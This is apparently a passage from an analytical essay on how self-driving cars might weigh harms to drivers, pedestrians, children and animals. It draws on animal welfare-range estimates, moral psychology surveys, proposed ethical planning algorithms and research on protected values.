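A third view gives people lexical priority, so that no amount of harm to animals can outweigh any harm to a person. Germany's rule 7 comes close to this for cars. But if one option reduces a person's risk of a bruise by one in a billion, strict priority requires choosing it even if it kills a thousand dogs. Harm to animals would affect the choice only when the options were equally harmful to people, which hardly ever happens.

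Robert Nozick discussed a less extreme position, which *Are the folk utilitarian about animals?* (Kahane and Caviola, 2022) calls the hybrid view. It allows harming some animals for a greater good but gives people rights against being used this way. Because it restricts what someone may do to people, it doesn't imply that a person's bruise is worse than a thousand dogs' deaths.

Most people don't seem to draw such a sharp line between humans and animals. Caviola, Kahane and colleagues (2021), in *Utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people?*, found that people were most reluctant to harm one individual to help others when the individuals were humans, and progressively less reluctant for dogs, chimpanzees and pigs. These results fit the graded-status view better than either of its rivals, although mental capacities can't explain why dogs ranked above chimpanzees.

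### Estimating welfare ranges

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises funders, has made the most detailed attempt to estimate r. Its Moral Weight Project covered 11 farmed species. The project assumed that s is 1 and that hedonism is true, meaning that welfare consists entirely of pleasant and unpleasant experiences. A welfare range then measures how intense an animal's pleasures and pains can be.

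Nobody can measure that intensity directly, so the researchers worked from indirect evidence:

1. They started from theories of what pleasure and pain are for, such as marking things as good or bad, comparing options on a common scale, and learning.
2. They listed more than 100 traits, or proxies, that might go with more intense experience on at least one theory. Examples are parental care, having a concept of oneself, and reversal learning, the ability to stop a rewarded response and switch to another.
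3. They searched the scientific literature for evidence of each trait in each species. When they found nothing relevant, they marked the trait as unknown, and the missing data lowered the species' estimate.
4. They combined the results in several models and ran Monte Carlo simulations, which draw repeatedly from the possible values to show how widely the estimates spread.
5. They adjusted for the possibility that some animals experience more per second than humans do, and for the probability that the species is sentient at all.

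These are three of the results, with a human at 1:

| Species | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pig | 0.005 | 0.515 | 1.031 |
| Chicken | 0.002 | 0.332 | 0.869 |
| Shrimp | 0 | 0.031 | 1.149 |

The chicken's 0.332 compares the intensity of experiences at a given time, not the value of whole lives, so it doesn't mean that three chickens are worth one person. It is most useful for comparing suffering. Suppose a caged hen is halfway from a neutral state to the worst she can experience, and a cage-free hen is a quarter of the way. If the scales for humans and hens are symmetrical around neutral, a year without the cage is worth 0.25 × 0.332 = 0.083 of a year of healthy human life. Keeping 12 hens out of cages for a year would therefore do as much good as preventing one DALY. At the 5th percentile of the chicken estimate, it would take 2,000 hens.

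Rethink Priorities gives no figure for dogs. If a dog resembles a pig, the median is close to the 0.5 in the worked example, but the uncertainty is enormous:

| Dog's welfare range | Weight of a dog's death | Dogs per driver | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 (pig, 5th percentile) | 0.00075 | 1,333 | C: verge |
| 0.1 | 0.015 | 67 | C: verge |
| 0.515 (pig, median) | 0.077 | 13 | B: ditch |
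| 1.031 (pig, 95th percentile) | 0.155 | 6 | B: ditch |

Rethink Priorities puts more trust in the broader conclusion that the welfare ranges of humans and the vertebrates it studied are within a factor of ten of each other. It is 65% confident in this, assuming hedonism and sentience. If true, this would rule out ignoring pigs, but it would not settle where the car should go, because the choice changes at a welfare range of about 0.15.

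### What critics say about the estimates

Rethink Priorities thinks that rejecting the assumption of hedonism might cut the estimates for animals by about two-thirds, but not by much more, because pleasure and pain are important on most theories of welfare. Its *Theories of Welfare and Welfare Range Estimates* puts the likely effect at less than a factor of ten. Cutting the dog's range from 0.5 by two-thirds makes forty dogs equal to one driver, which still narrowly favours the ditch. Cutting it by a factor of ten raises the number to 133, which favours the verge.

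McMahan's view gives less weight to a newborn's death. On this view, a dog also loses less by dying, because it has few plans and weak mental links to its own future. Someone who accepts this should further reduce the weight given to a dog's death, even if its pain is as intense as a human's.

In *Reasons To Be Skeptical Of Rethink Priorities's Moral Weights Project*, Brobin (2026) objects to how the project handles its proxies. One model counts how many of 48 behavioural traits a species has, so a shrimp and a bonobo both get credit for being social, although a bonobo's social life is probably far more complex. A longer list of narrow abilities would probably favour the more sophisticated animals. And if some traits multiply each other's effects, adding them gives the wrong answer. Brobin also points out that the researchers had to use their own judgement to choose and weight the models.

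Rethink Priorities concedes that treating traits as either present or absent is crude, but doesn't know how to grade a trait such as parental care without building in a bias towards humans. It also accepts that future research may find that animals lack many of the traits whose presence is still unknown. It thinks this could justify a discount of 25% to 50%, but not 90%.

Bob Fischer, who edited the book based on the project, stands by its main claim. He writes in *New Open Access Book* that many farmed animals can probably have pains "that aren't that much less intense" than human ones. But in a reply to Brobin, he agreed with all the listed limitations and called the models "toy models" that nobody should trust on their own. He noted that grading the traits would lower some estimates, while more research on neglected species such as fish would raise others.

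Fischer's reply also shows how much the estimates depend on the starting point. By default, the project minimises any difference between species that the researchers can't justify. That is reasonable for someone who starts out thinking that animals' pains are probably much like ours, but someone who starts with the opposite view could keep a much lower number given the same patchy evidence. The medians are therefore better evidence of what follows from the project's assumptions than of how much a pig can suffer.

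### Experiments with people and animals

Surveys instead ask people for the trade-off directly. Alexander (2019), in *Cortical Neuron Number Matches Intuitive Perceptions Of Moral Value Across Animals*, asked 50 Tumblr users who believed that animals have moral value how many of each animal equal one human. The median answers were 35 pigs, 50 cows and 500 chickens. The respondents were self-selected, 21 of them were vegetarians, and Alexander later partly retracted the post. The question also didn't specify whether it was about deaths or suffering.

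Participants in the Moral Machine strongly preferred saving people over pets, but its groups had at most five members. In *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do*, Wilks, Caviola and colleagues (2021) used larger groups. They told 207 children aged five to nine and 222 American adults that two boats were sinking and only one could be saved. In some questions, one boat held a person and the other held 1, 2, 10 or 100 dogs or pigs. In others, one boat held an animal and the other held up to 100 people. Participants could also say that they couldn't decide.

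| Boats | Children | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| One person or one dog | 35% person, 28% dog | 85% person, 8% dog |
| One person or one pig | 57% person, 18% pig | 93% person, 3% pig |
| One person or 100 dogs | 71% dogs | 61% person |

According to the paper's abstract, almost all adults would save one person over even 100 dogs or pigs, but the figure is 61%, a much smaller majority. If harms add, the adults who chose the person give a dog's death less than 0.01 of the weight of a person's death, which would send the car onto the verge. The experiment can't show how much less, because 100 was the largest number of animals offered, and some of these adults might have chosen the person over any number.

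Children and adults gave similar ratings of how intelligent humans, dogs and pigs are and how much they can feel, so the gap between their choices is unlikely to come from different beliefs about r. Children's liking for dogs doesn't seem to fully explain the gap either. In a second study, Wilks and colleagues asked 61 children and 64 adults what someone who always does the right thing would choose, and the pattern was much the same.

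Caviola, Schubert and colleagues (2022), in *Humans first*, tested adults' reasons more directly. They told 250 Americans about humans and chimpanzees who had a fatal disease and could all suffer equally, with enough medicine to treat only one. When the human and the chimpanzee had the same relatively high mental capacity, 78% favoured the human. When the chimpanzee had the higher capacity, 66% favoured the human and 13.6% the chimpanzee. Mental capacity had some effect, since 48% favoured the more capable of two chimpanzees and 32.4% the more capable of two humans.

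In *Becoming Speciesist* (2025), Caviola, Wilks and colleagues ran a similar test with children. In their story, a magical snowfall had made some people and monkeys very clever and others much less so, without changing how much they could feel. The researchers questioned 58 children and 64 adults in the United States, and 94 children and 91 adults in Spain. When a person and a monkey were equally clever, adults in both countries favoured the person more strongly than children did.

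When the Spanish participants chose between one person and five monkeys, the adults' preference for the person almost disappeared. On a scale from −1 (everyone saves the person) to 1 (everyone saves the monkeys), the adults averaged −0.71 for a clever person against one ordinary monkey, but −0.15 against five. With five monkeys, adults and children no longer differed significantly. A nearly even split at five to one implies a weight of a little under 0.2 for a monkey, almost twenty times the upper limit that most of the American adults implied for a dog. The studies differed in species, country and method, so it is hard to know why the weights are so far apart, and neither result is a safe basis for a weight.

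Together, the experiments suggest that many adults give humans extra weight just for being human, rather than estimating how much each victim would lose. The evidence isn't conclusive, because participants told that two individuals have equal minds may still assume that one has longer to live or more relatives who would grieve. The weight people give dogs may also depend on how they approach the question. Caviola and Capraro (2020), in *Liking but devaluing animals*, found that people distinguished between animals by likeability when thinking emotionally and by moral status when thinking deliberately.

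Further studies in *Humans first* found that many participants thought every individual should put its own species first, so a chimpanzee should save a chimpanzee. On that view, a human should save a human, but the human's death wouldn't necessarily make the outcome worse. A weight inferred from such choices reflects loyalty to one's own species, so it doesn't belong in a sum meant to measure how bad an outcome is for everyone affected.

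Wilks and colleagues suggest that adults' strong preference for humans is partly an ideology they pick up from society. Learning it that way wouldn't make it false, and if it did, the same objection could apply to children's views, which may also have social sources. City children mostly meet animals as pets and cartoon characters, and in the first study, children who had regular contact with dogs gave dogs more weight.

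## The driver's death and how vehicles would use the weights

Every weight so far has used the driver's death as its unit, but the driver is also an adult. If a list already counts adults' deaths, there must be a reason to list the driver's separately. Some engineers see no such reason. Pickering and Burnham (2022), in *Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Collision Injury Severity Levels for Ethical Decision Making*, put injuries to occupants and pedestrians on one cost scale and assume that everyone involved has equal value.

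### Reasons for treating the driver differently

People usually think they may protect their own lives even when a stranger's death would be just as bad. Suppose a woman's brakes fail on a mountain road and she can either go over the edge or hit a cyclist. Many people would excuse her for saving herself. Now suppose the same thing happens while she is asleep in the back of an automated car. She isn't making the choice, and the car has no life of its own to protect.

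The permission still holds only if the car acts on her behalf. Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2020) suggest in *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* that passengers may see the car as their proxy and expect it to be partial to them and their families. That is more plausible for someone who owns the car than for someone who hailed it. Even when the woman is driving, the permission concerns what she may do and doesn't make her death a worse outcome than the cyclist's.

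Consent, by contrast, is a reason to give the driver's death less weight. Millan-Blanquel, Veres and Purshouse (2020), in *Ethical Considerations for a Decision Making System for Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that a healthy adult who gets into a car can understand the risk, whereas a child or an incapacitated person doesn't consciously accept it. This reason applies to adult passengers as well as drivers. But it is weak, because pedestrians also know that roads are dangerous, and accepting the ordinary risk of a crash is different from agreeing to be the one the car sacrifices.

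A driver who created the danger also has a weaker claim, as in the earlier case of the driver who overrode the speed limit. An occupant who isn't driving has usually created no danger beyond helping to bring a heavy, fast machine onto the road. In *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022) would assign motorised road users a small responsibility for this however well they behave, since there would be hardly any traffic deaths without them.

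The maker's duty to sell a safe product is the only reason for favouring the customer that gets stronger when the car drives itself, because the company then controls the steering. But that duty doesn't entitle a carmaker to move danger onto a cyclist, just as a boiler maker can't protect its customers by venting fumes into the flat next door. At most, the duty could justify favouring the customer when the options are otherwise equal.

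| Reason | Adult driving | Adult owner being driven | Child being driven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to favour oneself | May protect own life | Only if the car acts for the owner | Only through a parent |
| Consent to risk | Lowers the weight | Lowers the weight | No effect |
| Having created the danger | Lowers it, especially if at fault | Lowers it slightly | No effect |
| Maker's duty to a customer | Hardly applies | May raise it slightly | May raise it slightly |

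A single weight for all occupants would therefore be a mistake, because neither reason for lowering it applies to a child in the back seat.

In the car example, lowering the driver's weight, v, matters much more than raising it. The ditch becomes the better option once v falls below 0.96, as in the case of the driver at fault. The verge scores 0.048 + 0.01v, so the car wouldn't brake towards the child unless v rose above 10.2, which is far more partiality than any of these reasons could justify.

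### What people approve of and what they would buy

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015), in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, asked Americans about these choices in six online surveys. In the first survey, 76% of 182 participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. The second survey varied the number of pedestrians, and only 23% of participants approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian.

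Those answers don't show that people give the passenger extra weight, because someone who counts the passenger's and the pedestrian's deaths equally also has no reason to want the car to swerve when only one pedestrian is in danger.

People favor themselves and their companions when they think about buying a car. In the third survey, participants imagined riding with someone else, such as a family member. They still rated the sacrifice as moral, but their median likelihood of buying a car that would sacrifice them both was 19 on a scale up to 100, compared with 50 for a car that protected its passengers at all costs. In the fourth survey, participants divided 100 points among several algorithms. The algorithm that killed its passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for use in other people's cars, but 33 for a car they would buy themselves.

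Regulation would stop people from leaving the sacrifice to others, but participants disliked regulation too. In the last survey, the median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without a government rule requiring cars to minimise casualties and 21 with one. Bonnefon and colleagues conclude that such a rule might delay a safer technology and so cause more deaths than it prevented.

Suppose, for example, that 1,000 people a year would die if everyone drove themselves, and that automated cars prevent 90% of the deaths on the trips they take over. If half of all driving is automated, 550 people die. If the rule cuts the automated share to a quarter, at least 750 die, even if automated cars never kill anyone.

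The argument depends on whether people would really avoid these vehicles. The participants were answering questions that described their own deaths, about a product they couldn't yet buy, and Bonnefon and colleagues warn that the gap may not last. If it does, it gives a regulator a reason to tolerate some partiality towards occupants, but it isn't evidence that an occupant's death is worse.

### Ethical Valence Theory

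Evans and colleagues propose a complete procedure, called Ethical Valence Theory, for crashes the car can't avoid. Each road user has a claim on the car, which is stronger the more seriously a collision would injure them. Each also has a "valence", a rank based on how important the public thinks it is to protect that kind of person. The car then uses a "moral profile" to settle conflicts between the people inside it and those outside.

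The procedure starts when every available action would endanger the passengers, endanger someone else or break a traffic rule. The car then looks up each person's rank. In the example table, pedestrians under 18 come first, followed by pedestrians over 65, young passengers, old passengers, other adult pedestrians and other adult passengers. Evans and colleagues based this order on studies of whom people in Western societies prefer to spare. They accept that rules like Germany's might leave the ranking with little besides categories such as "cyclist" and "pedestrian".

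Even an innocent-looking category can have bad effects. In a case from Goodall, a car must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom is wearing a helmet. Hitting the one with the helmet probably does less harm, but it gives riders a reason not to wear helmets.

Next, the car estimates harm by multiplying each person's change of speed in the collision by a vulnerability factor. The factor is 1/(1 − P), where P is the probability of serious injury at that speed according to crash data. The threshold for a severe collision also comes from these data and is usually the speed change that gives a 10% chance of serious injury. It is 7.78 metres per second for a frontal crash between cars, 5.56 for a crash on the driver's side and 6.94 for a pedestrian. Because the car may not go exactly where it steers, the calculation averages over the intended result and neighbouring ones, usually giving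 the intended result a probability of 0.8.

The two example profiles are these:

- Risk-averse altruism protects the person with the highest rank, unless the danger to the car's passengers is severe.
- Threshold egoism protects the passengers, unless the danger to someone with a higher rank is severe.

Evans and colleagues test both on a car with three occupants that must hit another car, a young pedestrian or a wall.

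| Profile | At 15 metres per second | At 7.5 metres per second |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse altruism | Hits the pedestrian | Hits the wall |
| Threshold egoism | Hits the wall | Hits the pedestrian |

At the higher speed, the altruistic car runs over a young person to protect its passengers, and the egoistic car drives its passengers into a wall. Every option causes severe harm at that speed, so each profile's exception applies. In the worst crashes, a buyer who chose a setting by its name would get the opposite of what they expected.

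The harm estimates are also doubtful. At about 14 metres per second (50 km/h), the formula gives 15.71 for the pedestrian and 15.80 for the occupants of a car that hits the wall. It therefore predicts slightly less harm to the pedestrian, which is hard to believe when the occupants have seat belts and a crumple zone. Evans and colleagues call their vulnerability factor imperfect, and this result suggests that it is too crude to use for choosing between victims.

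### From valences to weights

In the original theory, valences only put people in order. Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Driving Without Ethics*, turn them into numbers. One of their rules chooses the action a that minimises

Σ wᵢhᵢ(a)

where hᵢ(a) is the expected harm to road user i and wᵢ is the weight that comes from that person's valence. This is the weighted sum of harms again, with a separate weight for each person.

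The 2020 paper's figures for the crash at 15 metres per second can go straight into this formula:

| What the car hits | Harm to its occupants | Harm to the other car | Harm to the pedestrian | Total, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other car | 7.02 | 15.12 | 1.57 | 23.71 |
| Pedestrian | 2.46 | 1.68 | 12.57 | 16.71 |
| Wall | 12.64 | 0 | 1.57 | 14.21 |

With equal weights, the car hits the wall. It hits the pedestrian instead if harm to its occupants counts more than 1.25 times as much as harm to anyone else. At the lower speed the threshold is 1.34, so most weights lead to the same choice at both speeds and the odd reversal disappears.

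But the table treats each vehicle as one road user. If the sum counts people instead, the harm to the car's three occupants counts three times and the harm to the two people in the other car counts twice. Hitting the wall then scores 39.49 and hitting the pedestrian 23.31. Whether the sum counts vehicles or people matters more here than any plausible partiality towards the passengers.

The weights also apply when no crash is imminent. The planning system subtracts a penalty from its reward whenever the car gets close to someone, and it multiplies that penalty by the person's weight. A car will therefore slow down or leave more room when it approaches someone with a higher weight than its passengers.

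Evans and colleagues don't supply values for the weights. They suggest choosing a set of standard cases, deciding what the car should do in each, and searching for weights that produce those results. This is the method of inferring weights from choices, and it leaves open who decides what the car should do in those cases.

They also offer an egalitarian rule, which multiplies each person's weighted harm by a variance to penalise unequal outcomes. If the variance measures how unequally an action spreads harm, the rule has a serious flaw. An action that inflicts a harm of 10 on each of two people has no variance and scores zero, so it ranks above one that inflicts harms of 1 and 2.

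### The Ethical Decision Head

Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *The Ethical Decision Head*, tried to learn the values from people instead. Their system takes over when braking can't prevent a collision, and it either keeps the car on course or swerves left or right. They train it with the reward

R = αR_base + βR_learned + λR_explicit

R_base covers fixed safety constraints, R_learned predicts which actions people will find more ethical, and R_explicit contains a written moral rule. The default weights are α = 0.3, β = 0.7 and λ = 0, so the written rule has no effect.

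These coefficients set how far the system follows the safety constraints and how far it follows human opinion, not how it trades one harm against another. Any weight it gives a passenger's death relative to a pedestrian's is inside the network that computes R_learned, where nobody can look it up.

To train that network, Mbrice and colleagues showed people pairs of driving sequences and asked which was more ethical. They fitted the answers with the logistic formula used in models of the Moral Machine. They also wrote 200 crash scenarios and a codebook that gave a "utilitarian" answer to each, meaning the action that hit the fewest pedestrians. They then tested how often the system's choices matched the codebook.

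After training with human feedback, the system agreed in 42.5% of test scenarios. Without the feedback, agreement peaked at 90.3% during training. Mbrice and colleagues attribute the difference to the raters, who they say rewarded self-sacrifice and inaction over steering harm towards someone else, and they say the system learned ethics as people practise it.

The evidence for that is thin. There were only two raters, both from a college population. The trained system never swerved left, although swerving left was the codebook's answer in half of the 200 scenarios, so a car that always swerved left would have done better. A moral preference for self-sacrifice wouldn't obviously rule out swerving left. The plots show the learned reward levelling off while the true score kept falling, which the researchers describe as overfitting to noise in the preferences.

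The codebook and the written utilitarian rule both count only pedestrian casualties, so they give the driver's death a weight of zero, which is not what utilitarians believe. A rater who thought passengers mattered too would have disagreed with the codebook for good utilitarian reasons.

The written "Kantian" rule subtracts 100 if the car swerves and hits a pedestrian but nothing if it stays on course and hits five. The codebook's Kantian answer is always "maintain course", so Mbrice and colleagues treat the system's success at learning it only as a check that the training worked.

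### Rankings that the user chooses

Millan-Blanquel and colleagues use rankings instead of numbers. They list eight concerns, including harm to passengers, people outside the car, children inside it, animals and objects, and rank them differently under six ethical settings, from which the owner chooses on a menu. Altruism puts people outside the car first and passengers second, while egoism reverses the two. The deontological setting, based on duties and rights, gives children in the car the same top priority as people outside and puts adult passengers well below them, because the adults accepted the risk. Animals come seventh in every setting, just above objects.

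The owner's egoistic setting applies only when there are as many passengers as people outside, because the designers hold that one life can't outweigh two.

A ranking needs no calibration, but it can't reflect how likely or how large each harm is. In the car example, a strict reading of the altruistic setting sends the car into the ditch, the only option with no risk to the child. The egoistic setting makes it brake, the only option with no risk to the driver. Neither setting sends the car onto the verge, where both risks are small. Millan-Blanquel and colleagues had not yet tried their rankings in a simulation.

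They also describe an earlier proposal by Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor for an "ethical knob". In one version, the user sets the weight of a passenger's life relative to other people's, which is v in the car example. Changing v within the range 0.96 to 10.2 would make no difference on that bend.

### Small risks instead of chosen victims

Most of these procedures are for cases where a crash is known to be imminent and the car has to select a victim. Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, argues that real cars aren't in that position. A car makes a sequence of decisions while its surroundings change. Its sensors have limited range, other objects block their view, and the scene has changed by the time the computer has processed the sensor data. The car therefore works with probabilities and chooses actions for their expected reward over time.

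Roff adds that a system that learns from experience would need to practise on hundreds or thousands of crash dilemmas, and somebody would have to supply the right answer to each because the system can't discover it through training. Attention to rare dilemmas also distracts people from ordinary safety and from the question of who will benefit from automated cars.

Poor classification strengthens the objection. If the car on the bend detects a dog on the verge, but there is a probability p that it is a second child, the expected weight is 0.02 + 1.48p. A p of 0.0015, or about 1 in 670, is enough to switch the choice to the ditch. That small chance of having mistaken a child for a dog has as much effect as changing the number of dogs that equal one driver from fifty to forty-five. Engineers would probably save more lives by improving the camera than by refining the weight.

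Vehicles would still need weights. Roff accepts that engineers have to set priorities among conflicting objectives, and wants them to be open about how they do it. *Autonomous driving new algorithm distributes risk fairly*, from IEAI, the Munich institute for AI ethics, applies the point to everyday driving, where when a car brakes and how much distance it keeps also affect who bears more of the risk.

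Suppose a car is overtaking a cyclist. Moving half a metre further out would lower the cyclist's risk of death by 3 in a million but raise the passenger's by 2 in a million, because of oncoming traffic. If only these risks matter, staying put implies a weight on the passenger's death at least 1.5 times that on the cyclist's, even if nobody at the company has ever discussed the question.

Geisslinger and colleagues built a planner that makes such weights explicit. It generates many possible paths and estimates each person's risk, meaning expected harm, on each path. It rejects paths above a maximum acceptable risk if there is a safer alternative. It then compares the remaining paths on comfort, progress and this risk score:

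J = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R

J_B is the average risk, J_E the average difference in risk between pairs of people, and J_M the worst injury anyone might suffer, however unlikely. J_R reduces how much risk counts when it falls on people responsible for the danger, but it is supposed never to make harming them an advantage.

The printed formula doesn't guarantee that. J_B divides the total risk by the number of road users, but J_R doesn't. With five road users, one unit of risk to a person with a responsibility of 0.5 adds 0.2 to J_B and 0.5 to J_R. Because J_R is subtracted, the total falls by 0.3w_B, so on these two terms alone, endangering that person would improve the car's score. Dividing both terms by the same number fixes the problem.

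Geisslinger and colleagues left the weights to a future social consensus and used equal weights in their tests. Equal weights aren't neutral, because the terms have very different ranges. The risks on a normal trip are tiny, while J_M doesn't account for probability and can be large. The planner raises J_M to a power to shrink it, and the choice of that power affects the result as much as the choice of weight.

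In 2,000 simulated scenarios, the planner exposed pedestrians and cyclists to much less risk than one that minimised only the car's own risk, with about the same risk to the car. The results from simulated crashes were less clear, since the two planners did similar harm to pedestrians and cyclists. There were few crashes, and the other road users didn't react to the car, so the researchers left out the responsibility term.

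Weights can also be ordinary settings in a program. In *Learning to Drive Ethically*, Li and Okhrin (2025) train a car with a reward of 25 for arriving, −10 for hitting a vehicle, and −15 for either hitting a pedestrian or cyclist or leaving the road. This part of the training therefore penalizes leaving the road as heavily as running someone over. A separate cost term limits the risk to all road users, but it also needs weights.

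Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, tested what happens when the balance between risk to the car and risk to others changes. They object that earlier planners estimated risk only from the car's point of view. A collision with a car endangers a cyclist more than the car's passengers, and a driver who has the car in a blind spot can't predict what it will do. Their planner can minimise the car's own risk, the risk to others, or the average of the two.

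Across 683 simulated scenarios, using the average instead of the car's risk alone raised the car's risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and lowered the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%. Total risk was also equal or lower, which can't be inferred from these percentages alone because they have different baselines. The car still drove assertively when others could predict its movements. In one merging scenario, it accelerated into a narrow gap when the other drivers were fairly certain what it would do, and waited for a wider one when they weren't.

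Minimising only the risk to others produced the highest total risk of the three, because it put the car itself in so much danger. In these simulations, where the other vehicles didn't respond to the car, road users as a whole faced more risk when the driver got no weight than when the driver got all of it.

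## Harms that people will not or cannot trade

A weighted sum needs a trade-off rate for every pair of harms, but many people give no number when an analyst asks for one. In the survey in Ghana and Kenya, for example, 38% of respondents preferred saving one more child to any amount of cash for other families. The implications for the sum depend on why people give no number.

### Four reasons for giving no number

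Someone who can't say how many dogs' deaths are as bad as one driver's may be in any of these positions:

- They don't know the rate. They may be sure that one dog counts for less than a driver and a million dogs for more, but have no idea where the balance lies.
- They refuse to state a rate, because they find the question offensive or distrust how the analyst will use the answer.
- They give people lexical priority, so no number of dogs' deaths could be as bad as the driver's.
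- They think the outcomes are incomparable, which means that neither is better and they aren't equally good.

People may fail to give an exchange rate between two harms because they don't know enough to set one, which better evidence may fix. Someone who refuses to give a rate may or may not have one. Others give one harm lexical priority, which means that avoiding any amount of it matters more than avoiding any amount of the other. This produces a definite ranking, but a weighted sum can't always reproduce it. If two outcomes are incomparable, neither is better and they aren't equally good, so any pair of scores misdescribes them by ranking one above the other or tying them.

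Follow-up questions can separate some of these positions. If the analyst asks about one dog, then a thousand, then a million, a person who doesn't know the rate will switch at some number, while a person with lexical priorities never will. People may also know the rate better than they think. *Protected Values, Range Effects, Guilt, and Tradeoff Difficulty in Moral Decision Making* cites evidence from 1988 that people find it hard to compare a higher risk of cancer with a lower risk of osteoporosis, but their judgements are often consistent and reliable.

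### Taboo trade-offs

Fiske and Tetlock's *Taboo Trade-offs* gives the example of asking people what their children are worth in money, a question they find morally offensive, not just confusing. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) explains the offence by the person's role. A parent who names a price no longer seems to be acting as a parent, so refusing to compare a child with money is part of being a parent.

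In a test of the idea, 127 students from political groups on an American campus judged five routine purchases, such as a house or a lawyer's services, and nine taboo ones, including votes, organs and the right to adopt an orphan. Average outrage was 2.68 for the routine purchases and 4.48 for the taboo ones, on a scale from 1 to 7. The taboo purchases hardly annoyed the libertarians, though, so outrage partly reflects the rules of a person's own group.

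In a second experiment, 228 participants read about Robert, a hospital director. In the taboo version, he could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a five-year-old called Johnny or on other hospital needs. In the "tragic" version, he had one liver and two equally sick boys. The researchers also varied whether Robert decided quickly or after long thought. These were the average outrage scores:

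| Robert's decision | After long thought | Quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo: spends the money on the hospital | 5.71 | 5.14 |
| Taboo: saves Johnny | 3.43 | 1.51 |
| Tragic: saves the other boy | 3.33 | 4.31 |
| Tragic: saves Johnny | 3.05 | 4.43 |

Taking a long time to decide made Robert look worse when he was weighing a life against money, even if he then saved Johnny, but better when he was weighing one life against another.

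Both results could come from what people infer about Robert's character, so they don't prove that participants gave Johnny's life infinite value. Most participants apparently thought that saving him was plainly right. Someone who struggles with an easy moral question looks callous, and so does someone who finds it easy to choose between two dying children.

Whether people find a trade-off taboo also depends on how it is described. The $1 million would have bought equipment and helped to recruit good doctors, which might have saved other patients. Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that people often accept a taboo trade-off after someone presents it as routine or tragic.

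The public is therefore less likely to object to a carmaker that weighs a child's death against a driver's than to one that weighs injuries against repair bills. But leaving repair costs out to avoid offence gives them a weight of zero, and a car that ignored them would wreck itself to prevent a scratch to a person.

### Protected values

Psychologists call values "protected" when people say they won't trade them, especially for money. Baron and Spranca (1997), in *Protected Values*, propose that these values come from rules about actions rather than judgements about outcomes. If so, people who refuse a trade should also care less about the quantity of harm, care more about their own part in it, see a moral obligation, feel angry at the thought of trading, and deny that any trade is necessary. In five studies, all five features were correlated with refusal. The correlations held even when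 the experimenters couldn't tell which values a participant was answering about, so participants weren't just trying to look committed.

Lim and Baron tested some of these features on students in Malaysia, Singapore and the United States. The students judged 20 actions, such as logging untouched forest and exporting toxic waste to poorer countries. In 54.5% of responses, they said the action "should not be allowed under any circumstances". The table compares these responses with those of students who would allow the action if the benefits were great enough.

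| Statement | Would allow for great benefits | Would never allow |
|---|---|---|
| It is worse if twice as many people do this | 50% | 36% |
| Nobody should invest in companies or governments involved in this | 51% | 84% |

That pattern fits a rule against taking part. Someone who refuses to take part in logging an old forest need not think that losing one tree is infinitely bad. An analyst who represents the refusal as an infinite weight has mistaken a view about what to do for a view about how bad the outcome is.

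Infinite weights also make the sum useless. Baron and Leshner (2000) point out in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* that if one survey respondent puts an infinite value on a forest, the average is infinite whatever everyone else says. If another respondent puts an infinite value on something that conflicts with the forest, the survey can't support any decision. Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues question whether infinite utility is a coherent idea.

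### Whether refusals reveal moral beliefs

Baron and Leshner ran seven experiments to test whether people who say they would never trade a value mean it. In one, they asked participants to think of a benefit great enough to justify an action they had ruled out. The share of protected values fell from 48% to 34% for the actions that participants reconsidered, and hardly changed for the others.

Another experiment concerned a genetically engineered wheat that might cause harm, such as a fatal allergic reaction in one eater in a million or the extinction of a wild plant. This table shows how often participants approved the wheat when its benefit was certain:

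| Chance of the harm | No protected value | Protected value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 86% | 43% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 72% | 28% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 51% | 10% |
| 1 in 10 | 34% | 8% |

Baron and Leshner call protected values "strong opinions, weakly held". Participants in the right-hand column had said that the wheat was acceptable only if it caused no harm, or was never acceptable, yet they approved it in 43% of cases when the risk was tiny. That is hard to reconcile with an absolute prohibition, because a regulator who accepts a one-in-ten-million chance of a death ten million times should expect one death. In a further experiment, approval also fell as the number of harmful events rose, although the number shouldn't matter to someone with an absolute objection. Treating tiny probabilities as zero might explain the first result, but it wouldn't explain the second.

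The form of the question also matters. In *Are Morally-Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of their Choices?*, Bartels and Medin gave 74 students problems such as whether to open a dam to save 20 species of fish when doing so would wipe out others downstream. Half the students had to name the largest loss they would accept. The rest answered yes or no for losses of 2, 6, 10, 14 and 18 species. Students with protected values accepted smaller losses than other students when naming a maximum, but larger losses when answering yes or no. Bartels and Medin suggest that a series of numbers implies some trade is appropriate, and that people who care most about fish then try to save as many as possible.

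Bartels (2008) found that moral rules affected people's approval of a harmful choice when they judged it alone. When they judged it alongside the alternative, the total harm affected their approval, but whether the harm was done or allowed did not.

*What's bad is easy*, however, describes people who still refuse to trade when the risk is very small, and survey respondents who wrote long complaints in the margins when asked for dollar amounts. Tanner and Medin (2004), in *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects*, found that whether outcomes were worded positively or negatively had no effect on people with strong protected values but a robust effect on people with few. Someone who refuses may therefore have a more settled view than someone who gives a number.

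When a survey respondent says they would "never" trade a harm, the answer is decent evidence that they follow a rule about actions, and often that they give the harm a large finite weight, but it is poor evidence of an infinite weight. To separate the rule from the weight, Baron and Leshner suggest asking about harms that nobody caused. For example, an analyst could ask whether a landslide that kills one driver is worse than a fire that kills fifty dogs.

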